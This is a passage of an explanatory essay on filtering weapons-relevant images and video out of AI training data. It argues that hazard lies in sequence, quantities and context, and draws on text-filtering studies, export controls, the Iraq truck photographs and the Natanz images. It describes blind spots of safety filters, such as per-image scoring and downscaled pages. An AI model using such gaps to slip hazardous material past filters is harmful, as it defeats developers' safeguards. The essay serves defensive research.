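# Why weapons-relevant hazard in images depends on sequence and context rather than single pictures

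## What does it mean for an image in training data to be hazardous?

Developers first train a general-purpose AI model on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text, images and video from which the model learns language, facts and skills. Some of that material could help a person make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, so some developers try to remove it before training. This filtering has a modest track record for text and almost none for images and video. One difficulty with images and video is deciding whether a filter should assess a single picture or the whole page or video it belongs to. A photograph of laboratory equipment is almost always harmless, but an ordered set of photographs with quantities and explanations can teach someone a procedure.

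OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video, which is too much for any team of people to look through.

### Scores, thresholds and units

Developers therefore sort the data with a classifier, a model that scores each item by how likely it is to be hazardous. They pick a threshold and remove everything that scores above it. Recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so catching more hazardous items usually means removing more harmless ones.

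Hazardous material is rare, which makes even a small false-positive rate expensive. Take a made-up corpus of a million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, and a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The filter catches 900 hazardous documents and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of what it removes deserved removal. Researchers often report a single number, the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are truly hazardous):

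F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This filter would have an F1 score of 0.94 on a test set that is half hazardous, but only 0.15 on the made-up corpus. So a developer can learn little from a high F1 score without knowing how common the hazard was in the test set.

Some dataset builders deliberately accept the extra false positives. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, excludes any image that at least one of several detectors flagged as "not safe for work". Safety filtering as a whole cut the pool by 2.1%, to 118.6 million images.

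A filter's unit of judgment is the amount of material it uses to compute a score, and its unit of removal is the amount it deletes or hides as a result. The two can differ. A filter could score one photograph and delete the whole web page, or score the whole page and delete one photograph. Some text filters hide single tokens. The unit of judgment limits accuracy because nothing outside it can affect the score.

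### Material that teaches, and material that offends

Procedural hazard is the danger that material will teach a person or a model how to carry out a harmful procedure, rather than just show an object connected with it. Developers already define their worst cases by what a person could do with a model's help. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons.

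One simple way to write this down is as a difference. Let K stand for everything a person already knows and has. The hazard of some material x is the amount by which x raises that person's chance of success:

H(x | K) = P(success | K and x) − P(success | K)

The value depends on K as well as on x. The same material may have no value to an expert, who already knows it, or to a complete beginner, who can't use it yet. If x is one picture from a page, the rest of the page belongs in K, so a score computed from the picture alone leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure.

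Hand bookbinding is a harmless example. A photograph of a needle, linen thread and a stack of folded paper shows that somebody is binding a book, but not how long to cut the thread, where to pierce the holes or which sheet to sew first. If the same photograph were the fourth of twelve on a page, with captions that gave the measurements, a patient reader could follow them to sew a book. Much of the equipment and science behind weapons is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and possible weapons uses, so recognising the object in a photograph rarely establishes what the photograph could help someone do.

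Nudity and gore differ from weapons-relevant hazards because people object to what the picture itself shows, and a viewer can usually recognize it without other context. Developers built per-image classifiers, which give each picture or video frame a hazard score independently of the others, largely for this sort of content. OpenAI's documentation for its moderation service, which outside companies use to screen content, includes an example in which a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

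According to the same documentation, the sexual, violence and self-harm categories accept images, except for sexual content involving minors, which OpenAI handles with a separate classifier. The "illicit" category, which covers advice or instruction on how to commit wrongdoing, accepts only text, and so does its violent variant, which covers procuring a weapon. If a customer sends an image with no text, the service returns a score of 0 for both, whatever the image shows. When OpenAI introduced these categories in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, it wrote that it was working to extend image support to more of them. The current documentation, whose code examples call GPT-6.2 Astra, still lists "illicit" as text only. The category for self-harm instructions does accept images, however, so OpenAI apparently thinks a classifier can detect at least some instruction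 in pictures.

Part of the gap may come from a shortage of training examples. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes the training of a moderation model, reports that public datasets for image moderation are fewer and smaller than those for text and cover a narrower range of harms. The model's developers made up the shortfall mostly with ordinary, harmless pictures, which help a classifier learn what not to flag but can't teach it much about rare hazards.

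### Three ways a picture reaches a model

How the developer formats the training data also affects what a filter can judge. The simplest format is the image-caption pair, which has one picture and one short text, with no neighbouring images or passages. LLaVA, an open model that handles pictures and text, learned from 558,000 such pairs, and the public LAION-5B collection holds 5.85 billion. A pair taken from a web page leaves out the rest of the page, and sometimes the original wording is lost too. *MindVL* (2025), which describes another model of this type, reports using a model to write new captions where the original text fitted the pictures badly. A bookbinding caption that gave the thread's length might then become "a needle and thread on a table".

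An interleaved document is a training example that keeps a page's text and pictures in their original order, with a placeholder in the text wherever a picture belongs. The training records behind *Xuanwu* (2026), a model for content platforms, use such placeholders for both images and videos. This format would preserve the whole bookbinding page, including its measurements and sequence, and would do the same for a harmful page. It also allows a document-level judgment, which is a single decision based on a document's pictures, captions and text together and in order.

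A video's frames come in order, along with speech and often on-screen text. A video-level judgment is one decision about the whole video, based on the ordered frames and any available words. But the model may receive much less than the whole video. OpenAI lists instructional material among the video it used for GPT-6 Astra and states that transcripts, captions or metadata represent the video in part. According to the *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, Google annotated that video-generating model's training videos with captions at several levels of detail. A text filter can score a tutorial that arrives as a transcript, but if it scores only the transcript, it will miss anything the demonstrator does by hand and never mentions.

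### What filtering has achieved for text

Two experiments from 2025 carry much of the evidence that removing hazardous material changes what a model knows. Both concern text and only text.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic scored every document in a pretraining corpus for CBRN content and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one model on the filtered data and the other on the unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities, including the chemistry and biology questions most likely to suffer. The effect is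 real but small, and even the unfiltered model didn't know much of the material.

Chen and colleagues also had trouble choosing a classifier. The best scorer in their tests was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions about what to flag (F1 of 0.96). A much smaller model that they had trained on labelled examples came close (0.94) and needed little enough compute to run over the whole corpus. But when they combined the two in a two-step filter, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the cause was the test documents, which a language model had written and which may not have looked much like real web pages. A developer who tests an image filter on tidy, made-to-order pictures could run into the same problem.

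O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, worked on biology and asked the harder question of whether the knowledge stays out if somebody tries to put it back. Their pipeline keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a technical list, and in the full version a small trained classifier decides on the rest. They erred towards removing too much, and for the main phase of pretraining they used the list alone, which removed 8.42% of documents.

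O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models with adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on the kind of text the filter had removed. They report substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards applied after pretraining had achieved, and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so the filter offers little protection against a user who already has that information.

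These results may carry over only partly to images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Weapons-related biology is a broad domain with its own vocabulary, which is why a crude word list is so effective. A bare photograph of a flask contains no words to match, so the least compute-intensive stage of the text pipeline has no direct counterpart for it. The filters in both experiments also assessed whole documents. If a developer scores each picture separately, the filter loses the surrounding page as well as the words. Both experiments also relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, which test a model's knowledge but not its ability to guide a person through a procedure.

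### What developers filter out of images

The clean-up of LLaVA's data is a good example of current practice because the researchers published their counts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) checked the pictures with LlavaGuard and the captions with Toxic-BERT. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 pictures, and a language model that reviewed its written reasons confirmed 7,111 of them. Toxic-BERT flagged 892 captions. They removed a pair if either the picture or the caption failed, for a total of 7,531 pairs, or about 1.3% of the dataset.

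The filter judged pictures and captions separately and removed the whole pair if either was flagged. The counts imply that only 472 pairs had both a flagged picture and a flagged caption, so about 94% of the removals were based on just one of the two. This approach seems fine for pornography or abuse, but it would miss a pair whose picture and caption are each innocuous and only instructive together. The filter's recall and false-positive rate are also unknown, because Kanjula and colleagues left checking its accuracy to future work.

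LlavaGuard's nine categories for single pictures include one for weapons and substance abuse and another for criminal planning. Researchers have used the weapons label on training data, but it falls well short of a filter for weapons procedures. LlavaGuard's policy also makes exceptions for educational, informational or artistic material in an appropriate context, and a picture separated from its page often has no context to check.

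Even for content that is objectionable on sight, clean training images don't guarantee a clean model. In one experiment in *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator was trained on about 1.5 million real web images that had all passed LlavaGuard, and 23.1% of its outputs were still unsafe. The paper cautions that a pool labelled 0% unsafe is only as clean as the labelling model's standard, but argues that missed images don't explain all of the unsafe outputs. An image generator is very different from a model that explains procedures, so the 23.1% figure shouldn't be applied to the latter. However, the results of any filter depend on who or what did the labelling.

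Other published pipelines stay close to the same categories. *MindVL* scored image-text pairs for pornography and violence, and *Xuanwu* used a safety model to intercept "not safe for work" and other violating content. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes an image classifier for dangerous, sexually explicit and violent content. "Dangerous" might cover some instructional pictures, but the card does not describe using the classifier to remove weapons procedures from a pretraining corpus.

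Published documents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Reflection, a newer company that releases open models, contain no clear case of a weapons-related filter for images or video. The nearest is in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). GPT-4o was trained on text, images, audio and video, and OpenAI wrote that it used its moderation service and safety classifiers to filter out data that could contribute to several harms, including CBRN. It did not specify whether the CBRN filtering covered anything besides text. The only filter for harmful content that the card explicitly ties to images is for image-generation data, and it targets explicit content such as graphic sexual material and child sexual abuse material. A year later, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the company reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters on a text-only dataset. This confirms that the filters work on text but doesn't show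 whether they also work on images.

Later documents give less detail. The training data passage in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a processing pipeline and the reduction of personal information. Google refers to "other modalities" in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, and the examples it gives are pornographic, violent and child-abuse content. Google cites "compliance, safety, and quality" metrics for Gemini Omni Flash's training videos. In the *Claude Fable 5* system card, Anthropic describes its process in very broad terms as "deduplication and classification".

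Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more open about what its filtering lacks. The company filtered sexual and similar content and personal data from Beam's corpus, and it writes that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". The passage does not mention weapons or images. Reflection's practical virology test of Beam was also text-only. It used the 107 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test that need no picture and left out the 172 that do.

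These documents don't cover Meta, xAI or Microsoft, and the Google and Anthropic cards describe models the companies have since replaced. Developers may also filter more than they disclose, since describing a weapons filter in detail would help people get around it. OpenAI said in the GPT-4o card that it put most of its effort elsewhere because filtering pretraining data alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms".

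## What can a single photograph show, and when is one picture enough?

A viewer can usually tell from a photograph what kind of equipment it shows. The equipment's purpose is much harder to tell, because hospitals, factories and weapons programmes buy many of the same machines. Governments have long faced this problem with exports, since they want to keep weapons programmes from buying equipment abroad without holding up ordinary trade. Their export rules are a good guide to which facts about an object matter, and a photograph doesn't show most of those facts.

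### What export controls ask about an object

*Commodity Jurisdiction*, guidance for exporters from the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lists four things that determine whether a company needs permission to export dual-use goods: the item's classification on the control list, the country it is going to, who will use it and what they will use it for. A photograph of the item would normally show none of the last three.

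A photograph often wouldn't settle an item's export classification, which depends on its technical parameters. Two presses in a bindery could look identical even if one exerted ten times the force. The Bureau calls pictures and sales brochures "often useful in classifying the product", but it can't complete a classification request without the parameters. Most US commercial exports need no licence, but an item that isn't on the control list may still need one if the buyer or the intended use is of concern. The same photograph could therefore accompany a sale that needs a licence and one that doesn't.

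Customs officers have to make a first guess from what is in front of them. *International Nonproliferation Export Control Program* (2011), a slide deck from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes Commodity Identification Training, a course that prepares them for this. The course regroups the goods on the control lists by appearance and category instead of function. Its nine modules range from electronic components to structural materials. Officers learn what each item looks like, how sellers usually mark and package it, and roughly what it should weigh and cost.

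An officer standing next to a crate can read the label, weigh the contents and check the price on the invoice. Someone looking at a photograph of the crate can see only its appearance and perhaps some of the markings.

The officer looks up the rest in the course's online reference, which has six panels for each item: a description, its weapons uses, the text of the controls, its civilian uses, its appearance and its packaging. Only the last two are mainly about what an officer can see. The officer can also search by company name, customs code or alternative product name, so a few words on a label may be more useful than the shape of the object. In harder cases, the officer can ask a technical specialist, which is called "reach-back". The slides describe both familiarity and reach-back as key in dual-use cases.

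So the training mostly teaches officers when to stop and ask. A per-image classifier could perhaps learn to do the same by flagging objects of a type sought for some weapons programmes. But if it can't look anything up or ask anyone, it would also flag pictures on many chemistry departments' websites. The slides don't report how often trained officers are right, so it's unclear how well even the first step works.

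Experts can disagree about what an object is for even when they can examine it in person. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American forces found two truck trailers, and the CIA concluded that they belonged to a production line for biological weapons. A senior defence official said that experts who had "crawled over this again and again" could think of no other plausible legitimate use. The Carnegie Endowment (2003), a think tank, said this was untrue because engineers at the Defense Intelligence Agency had thought of some. Iraqis said the equipment made hydrogen for weather balloons, and nobody had found any trace of biological agents on the trailers, according to *Powell's case for war*, an Associated Press review from August 2003. If engineers could disagree about a trailer they could walk around, a classifier with one photograph of it should not be very confident.

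### The trucks in the Iraq photographs

The same war provides a well-documented case of people reading too much into pictures of equipment. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. His evidence included a satellite picture of a munitions depot at Taji, where he said four of fifteen bunkers held chemical munitions. He then showed a close-up of one of the four, with one arrow pointing to a security building and another to a truck. He called the truck a "signature item" and said it was a decontamination vehicle, kept there in case something leaked (Powell, 2003, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*).

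The picture next to the close-up showed two of the bunkers on 22 December, as UN inspectors were arriving. The vehicles had gone, and Powell suggested that somebody had warned the Iraqis. The White House's *Slide 25* (2003) showed cargo vehicles at another site in May 2002. According to its caption, a decontamination vehicle "associated with biological or chemical weapons activity" was with them.

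Powell admitted that such photographs were "hard for the average person to interpret, hard for me", and said he was passing on what specialists saw in them. At least one outside specialist, the former UN weapons inspector Stephen Black, agreed with them. He reviewed the slides for CBS News and wrote that a truck of this kind "would be used exclusively in the handling of toxic materials".

A lot depends on the word "exclusively", as a made-up example shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a bunker holds chemical munitions, and that a truck like this stands outside 90% of the bunkers that do. If only 1% of ordinary bunkers have such a truck, seeing one should raise the analyst's estimate to about 91%. If 60% of ordinary bunkers have one, the estimate should rise only to about 14%. The analyst therefore needs to know how often the truck turns up in harmless places, and nobody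 can learn that from the picture. Most laboratory and industrial equipment is closer to the 60% case, since almost everyone who owns it is doing something harmless.

UN inspectors were in Iraq at the time and could check on the ground. Jorn Siljeholm, a Norwegian inspector, told the Associated Press on 19 March that the "decontamination vehicles" UN teams were led to always turned out to be water or fire trucks. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, had already raised doubts about the Taji pictures in the Security Council on 14 February. He pointed out that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity". His words appear in an Iraqi government reply, *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General* (Aldouri, 2003). Iraq was not a neutral party, but the Associated Press also reported Blix making this point.

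Before the speech, analysts at the US State Department challenged 38 claims in a draft, and the drafters removed or changed 28 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*. The passage about the truck stayed in, although the analysts had warned that Iraq's explanation might be plausible. Iraq had described an exercise that involved moving conventional explosives, and the analysts said a water truck was common at such an event.

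The truck mattered far beyond the speech. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was making chemical weapons again, and satellite pictures were their main evidence. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A distinctive type of tanker truck was present at suspect depots.
2. Trucks of this type had regularly accompanied Iraqi chemical munitions in the late 1980s and during the 1991 Gulf War, so these shipments were probably chemical too.
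3. There were many such shipments, so the army must already have chemical weapons throughout its supply system.
4. To have that many, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

Everything after the first step depends on the second, and uncertainty builds up with each inference. If an analyst were 80% sure of each of the three inferences, given the one before it, the conclusion would have only a 51% chance of following (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The agencies reported their conclusion with high confidence.

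Besides the truck, the analysts saw unusual security at some sites and, at one depot, levelled topsoil, perhaps to hide traces of a spill. But levelling the ground is also a common fire precaution at ammunition depots, and conventional explosives are a good reason to keep a fire truck nearby. A busy, ordinary depot could have produced all of these signs at once. The analysts seem to have counted them as several pieces of evidence for chemical weapons, although together they were closer to a single piece of evidence that the site was a depot.

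After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, inspected in depth the two sites with the strongest signs of chemical weapons. It found no chemical munitions at either. The American agency that analyses satellite imagery then re-examined its pictures of one of the sites, al-Musayyib, with the help of the site's former commanders, and concluded that the pictures showed ordinary maintenance and supply work. An official inquiry blamed the chemical weapons error mainly on analysts' heavy reliance on ambiguous signs in imagery.

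#### More photographs, or more activity?

Analysts had also believed that the truck traffic was increasing from March 2002, the month the United States expanded its satellite coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites. Imagery collection against Iraqi weapons targets more than doubled over 2001 and 2002. Al-Musayyib had not been regularly scheduled for imaging before March, so analysts had no earlier record to compare with the new pictures.

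Suppose a truck visits a depot on one day in ten. A satellite that photographs the depot on ten days will catch the truck about once, and one that photographs it on fifty days will catch it about five times. The number of sightings rises fivefold, but the share of pictures showing a truck stays at about 10%. The inquiry judged that some of the apparent increase may have come from the extra photographs, but it could not establish how much. Many of the analysts didn't fully understand that the photography schedule had changed.

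A developer who filters training data could make the same mistake. If the developer collects five times as many pages from university laboratories, a classifier will flag about five times as many pictures of laboratory equipment. The higher count would not show whether the corpus had become more dangerous.

Comparing a picture with earlier ones doesn't always resolve a disagreement. Powell also showed a line of trucks at a vaccine institute and called it "something we almost never see at this facility". One imagery analyst checked the older pictures and thought the traffic was routine. A colleague then did his own review and still thought it was unusual.

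#### What went wrong with the context

The analysts already had plenty of context: the history of the truck, the dates of the inspections and years of Iraqi obstruction. But the most important piece, that this type of truck still indicated chemical weapons, was an assumption carried over from the 1980s. Once they had accepted it, they could interpret almost anything else in the picture as consistent with it.

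The text around a picture can mislead a filter as well as help it. If a news article captions a photograph of a brewery's tanks "suspected weapons plant", a model that reads both may well classify the tanks as weapons equipment. A classifier trained on human labels can learn the same error, because the labellers may have relied on captions like this one.

Even if the caption were right, the photograph would not teach anyone how to make a weapon. Similarly, if the bunkers at Taji in Powell's slides had been full of chemical munitions, a picture of their roofs and a parked truck would still have had essentially no procedural hazard. Deciding whether an object is connected with weapons is difficult, and it doesn't establish whether a picture of the object would help someone make one.

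### What specialists learned from the Natanz photographs

An apparent counterexample is a set of photographs from Iran, from which experts learned a good deal. According to Iran Watch's *Ahmadinejad Tours Natanz, Announces Enrichment Progress* (2008), President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad toured the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on 8 April 2008, and his website published pictures of the visit. Foreign analysts were very interested in the plant because enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and they had seen little of its interior.

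Uskowi on Iran's *Iran Nuclear Program* (2008), a blog post about a New York Times article, reports 48 photographs, while World Nuclear News' *Shots from Natanz* reports 49. The lower figure fits the links in Lewis's *IR-2s on Display* (2008), which cover a range of fifty consecutive file numbers with two missing.

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, told the Times that the pictures were remarkable. "We're learning things," he said. Andreas Persbo, an analyst in London, called them "intel to die for". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, later described them in *Elusive Centrifuges* (2012) as a goldmine for people who wanted to understand Iran's progress.

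Lewis's blog post shows where much of this information came from. He recognised one component partly because another analyst had already published a description of it. He checked its size against the president, whose height had been in the news. He could not identify a second object, which somebody was holding in one of the pictures. He had a guess, but no reference pictures to check it against, and the other analyst's account of the design contradicted it. He wrote that the object might be "just a piece of junk" and asked his readers for help.

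Most of the readers discussed the components, but Arms Control Wonk's *More on the Ahmadinejad Visit to Natanz* (2008) quotes one, Geoffrey Forden of MIT, who noticed an Iranian flag on the table. He took it as a way of announcing that Iran had made the parts itself. Lewis noticed that the president's guide looked like the man who had shown the previous president around a couple of years earlier, and tried to work out what the guide's job was, adding, "But that is just a guess."

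Wellerstein spotted a small box above the president's head in one picture and recognized it as a camera that international inspectors had installed. He thought it sent them live footage, but a correspondent told him that the cameras at this plant only stored recordings for the inspectors to collect. So he was right about what the object was but apparently wrong about what it did. The mistake with the trucks was similar but had much more serious consequences.

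#### Information for an analyst and instruction for a novice

The photographs taught the analysts a lot, mostly about Iran: which equipment it had, how far it had got and who might be in charge. A novice would have seen only a politician walking between rows of machines. The intelligence was valuable, but it probably did almost nothing to anyone's chance of building or running the equipment, so by the earlier definition the photographs had very little procedural hazard.

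The case is harder with an engineer who already builds similar machines, because such a person might notice a design choice and save some time by copying it. Governments sometimes worry about this. Wellerstein recounts that in 2003 the CIA apparently decided that photographs of old Iraqi components were too sensitive for the web, after they had been online for a while. The decision shows that officials considered the risk, but not how large it was. Iran could choose what the cameras recorded, and Wellerstein assumes that it held things back.

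An AI model trained on a great deal of technical literature may be more like the engineer than the novice, and a photograph might supply a detail it was missing. This reasonable worry is related to an old legal debate about whether a collection of harmless items can itself be sensitive. But the photograph would have to contain the missing detail in a form the model could recognise. Lewis had years of background and dozens of pictures of the plant, and he still couldn't name one of the objects. For a developer concerned mainly about people with basic scientific training, photographs like these seem a low priority compared with material that explains what to do.

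### Images that contain a whole procedure

Some single images also contain instructions. A screenshot of the whole bookbinding page described earlier is one image file, but it teaches as much as the page did. A filter that treated all single images alike would treat those instructions like a photograph of a needle.

Several common kinds of image can work this way. They differ in how they show the order of the steps and what they tend to leave out.

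| Kind of image | How a reader finds the order | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned page | Lines of text or numbered steps | Whatever is on the next page |
| Annotated drawing | Numbered labels | The order, if the labels only name parts |
| Flow chart | Arrows | Amounts and timings |
| Table | Rows, if each row is a stage | The actions that the values belong to |
| Multi-panel infographic | The position or number of each panel | Detail too small to fit in a panel |

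The same kind of image can be instructive or nearly useless. A drawing of a sewn book with labels such as "spine" and "thread" teaches the names of the parts. A drawing that looks almost identical from across a room could provide most of a sewing pattern if its labels give the distance between the holes and number them in the order the needle passes through. Similarly, an origami crease pattern shows every fold in the finished model at once and leaves the reader to work out the order, while a step diagram shows the folds one after another.

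Flow charts can show what to do when a step goes wrong, which a series of photographs usually doesn't. For example, an arrow might lead back to the previous stitch if the thread isn't tight. A table is often the least complete of the five. A list of thread lengths for books of different heights doesn't help somebody who doesn't know how to sew one, but it might be exactly what a reader of an uncaptioned tutorial needs.

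Recognising objects is a poor way to find instructional images, whether they teach knitting or a harmful procedure. A knitting chart, for example, is a grid of symbols, one for each stitch, that a knitter works through row by row. It can contain the entire procedure for a sweater's front, yet it looks like an abstract pattern to somebody who can't knit. A classifier trained to recognise needles and wool would miss it because the chart doesn't depict any objects.

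Export rules also distinguish an object from the knowledge of how to make or use it. Exporters can submit "development," "production" or "use" data to the Bureau of Industry and Security for classification in its own right, and the bureau asks them to describe the hardware the data relates to. A photograph of a machine and a production drawing of it may both be single images, but only the drawing is much use to someone who wants to build the machine.

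#### Counting procedure instead of files

One way to compare images is to list what a person would need to know and check how much of it each image supplies. For sewing a simple book, the list might be the materials, the measurements, the hole positions, the sewing order and how to tie off the thread. A photograph of a needle, thread and folded paper supplies one of these five, the materials. Twelve uncaptioned photographs of the work might supply three, since they would show the materials, the order and the knot but no measurements. The screenshot of the captioned page supplies all five in a single file.

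The count is crude because some entries matter more than others, and one missing measurement can make the rest useless. Even a full list leaves out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by watching and doing. But the count still gives a better ranking than the number of files does, because the hazard depends on how much of the procedure an image contains.

A filter that followed this rule would have to check whether an image contains a procedure and whether that procedure is harmful. Nearly all instructional images would be harmless, because people mostly use charts and diagrams to explain furniture assembly, bus routes, the water cycle and the like. If a developer removed everything with arrows and numbered panels, the filter would catch few hazardous images and a huge number of harmless ones, and the model might get worse at reading diagrams.

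The second question is easier for this sort of image than for a photograph of equipment, because most of these images contain words. A developer can transcribe the words with software and run a text filter on the result. Even the simple list of technical terms that O'Brien and colleagues used would have something to match. Transcription works best on a scanned page. It may lose the arrows between the boxes of a flow chart or mix up the columns of a table, so a model that processes the layout as well as the words should do better there.

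The image also has to be large enough to read. To save compute, developers often shrink pictures before a filter scores them, which can turn a page of instructions into grey stripes. A model trained on the full-size version could then learn from text that was illegible to the filter. Scoring images at the size used in training would avoid this but take some extra compute.

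## What do order, quantities and combinations add?

A reader can often guess a missing step in a procedure, but rarely a missing measurement. Bread is a convenient example because most people know roughly how a loaf should turn out.

### The parts of a procedure

Imagine a web page that teaches sourdough baking in six photographs, each with a caption:

1. A jar of starter, the mixture of flour, water and wild yeast that makes the bread rise. Feed it and wait about six hours, until it doubles.
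2. A bowl with 500 grams of flour and 350 grams of water.
3. A hand adding 100 grams of starter and 10 grams of salt to the bowl.
4. Two hands folding the dough. Fold it four times, half an hour apart, then leave it for about three hours at 25 °C.
5. The dough, shaped into a ball, in a basket. Leave it in the fridge overnight.
6. The loaf going into the oven, for 45 minutes at 230 °C.

Someone who has never baked needs several kinds of information from this page, and no single medium is good at all of them.

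| What the reader needs | On the bread page | What usually carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Which things go together | Flour, water, starter and salt | A still picture, with a caption for things that look alike |
| The order | Folding before shaping, shaping before baking | Position on the page, numbered captions or the running order of a video |
| Amounts and conditions | Grams, hours and degrees | A caption or narration |
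| Signs that a step has worked | The starter has doubled, the dough wobbles | A still picture for size and colour, motion for texture |
| What to do if it hasn't worked | Wait longer if the kitchen is cold | Narration or text |

Most of these have exceptions. A photograph can give an exact quantity if it shows a legible kitchen scale display. Salt and sugar look the same in a picture, so a photograph of white crystals falling into a bowl leaves the reader unsure what to add. Pictures cover the last row worst, because people mostly photograph loaves that turned out well.

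### What happens when a piece goes missing

Six photographs can go in 720 orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). A baker could mix the flour and water before or after feeding the starter, but the later steps have to follow in a fixed order. So only 2 of the 720 orders work, and a reader who picked an order at random would have a 1 in 360 chance of getting it right.

Readers don't pick an order at random, though, because much of it is visible in the pictures. The dough is sticky in one photograph and a smooth ball in another, and it obviously goes into the oven last.

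In *Understanding Multimodal Procedural Knowledge by Sequencing Multimodal Instructional Manuals*, Wu, Spangher and colleagues (2021) shuffled the steps of illustrated how-to articles from the website WikiHow and recipes from the website Instructables. They then tested how well paid workers, and models trained for the task, could restore the order. Nobody had to order more than five steps. Five steps can be arranged in 120 ways, so random guessing would get a five-step manual right less than 1% of the time. The table gives the share of manuals that people and the best models put in exactly the original order.

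| Material shown | People, WikiHow | People, recipes | Best model, WikiHow | Best model, recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 47% | 65% | 5% | 16% |
| Text only | 67% | 79% | 59% | 57% |
| Both | 80% | 83% | 66% | 68% |

The people who failed were often close. Wu and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, a measure of how many pairs of steps are the wrong way round:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in the wrong order / all pairs)

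With pictures alone, people averaged 0.72 on WikiHow and 0.86 on recipes, which means they reversed about 14% and 7% of the pairs of steps. A five-step recipe has ten such pairs, so people would reverse fewer than one on average.

The steps in these manuals may be easier to put in order than those in most. Wu and colleagues picked WikiHow articles whose steps have a real order, which excludes pages like "How to be a good person". They asked workers whether the steps would work in any other order. Workers who read only the text found an alternative for 12 of the 100 recipes, while those who also had the pictures found one for only 3. The pictures apparently rule out some orders that the text alone allows.

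The model scores are five years old, so they are weak evidence about current models. How well current models handle order in video is a separate question. The human scores are probably less outdated, and they suggest that many readers can still follow a tutorial when its steps are shuffled.

Without the captions, the reader loses more. The six bread photographs would still show the ingredients and most of the order, but nobody can tell 10 grams of salt from 30 in a picture, or an oven at 230 °C from one at 180 °C. A baker could look up the missing quantities and temperatures in another recipe, because bread recipes are easy to find and mostly agree. A rare procedure may have no second source. The loss therefore depends on what the reader already has, which is the K in the earlier definition of hazard.

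Removing one picture from the middle, along with its caption, can do almost anything:

- Without the fifth, a reader would see folded dough and then a round loaf, and would probably work out that somebody shaped it.
- Without the third, the reader would have a jar of starter and a bowl of dough, and could guess that one goes into the other. But salt would have disappeared from the page entirely, and a beginner might not miss it until the first bite.
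- Without the fourth, a beginner might shape the dough straight after mixing it and bake something like a brick. An experienced baker would hardly notice the gap.

### Why the remedies differ

The effect of removing part of a page depends on which part is missing. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a beginner has no chance of baking a decent loaf without the page and a 60% chance with it. Shuffling the steps lowers that to 50%, removing the quantities lowers it to 20%, and hiding which ingredients go together lowers it to 5%. These losses of 10, 40 and 55 points add up to 105, more than the 60 points the whole page adds. Because the parts depend on one another, a developer can't give each part its own share of the hazard and add the shares up. The losses still help a developer decide what to remove, though their ranking will vary from one procedure to the next.

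If most of a document's hazard comes from quantities, it is mainly in words and numbers. A text filter can look for it in captions, transcripts and text transcribed from the pictures. Hiding those passages might be enough, and the model could then still learn from the photographs. This case takes the least work and is closest to what developers already do with text.

Hazard that comes from the order of pictures is harder to remove by cutting only a small part of the set. The ordering experiment suggests that readers will often repair a shuffled sequence and may also be able to fill in a missing picture, so a developer would probably have to remove several steps or the whole set. This hazard is also harder to detect, because the filter has to distinguish a tutorial from a gallery of the same objects. A score that stays the same however the pictures are rearranged can't use the sequence to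 do that.

In a combination, the sensitive information is which things belong together. Each item may be ordinary and may appear in a different photograph, so the filter has to assess them together, although it may not need their order. Removing a single item could work if readers couldn't guess it, as with the salt, but would be pointless if they could, as with the starter.

Real documents will usually mix all three. A developer can't tell from a page's high score alone which remedy applies, so it would help if the filter also reported which part of the procedure the score came from.

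### Skill that is hard to write down

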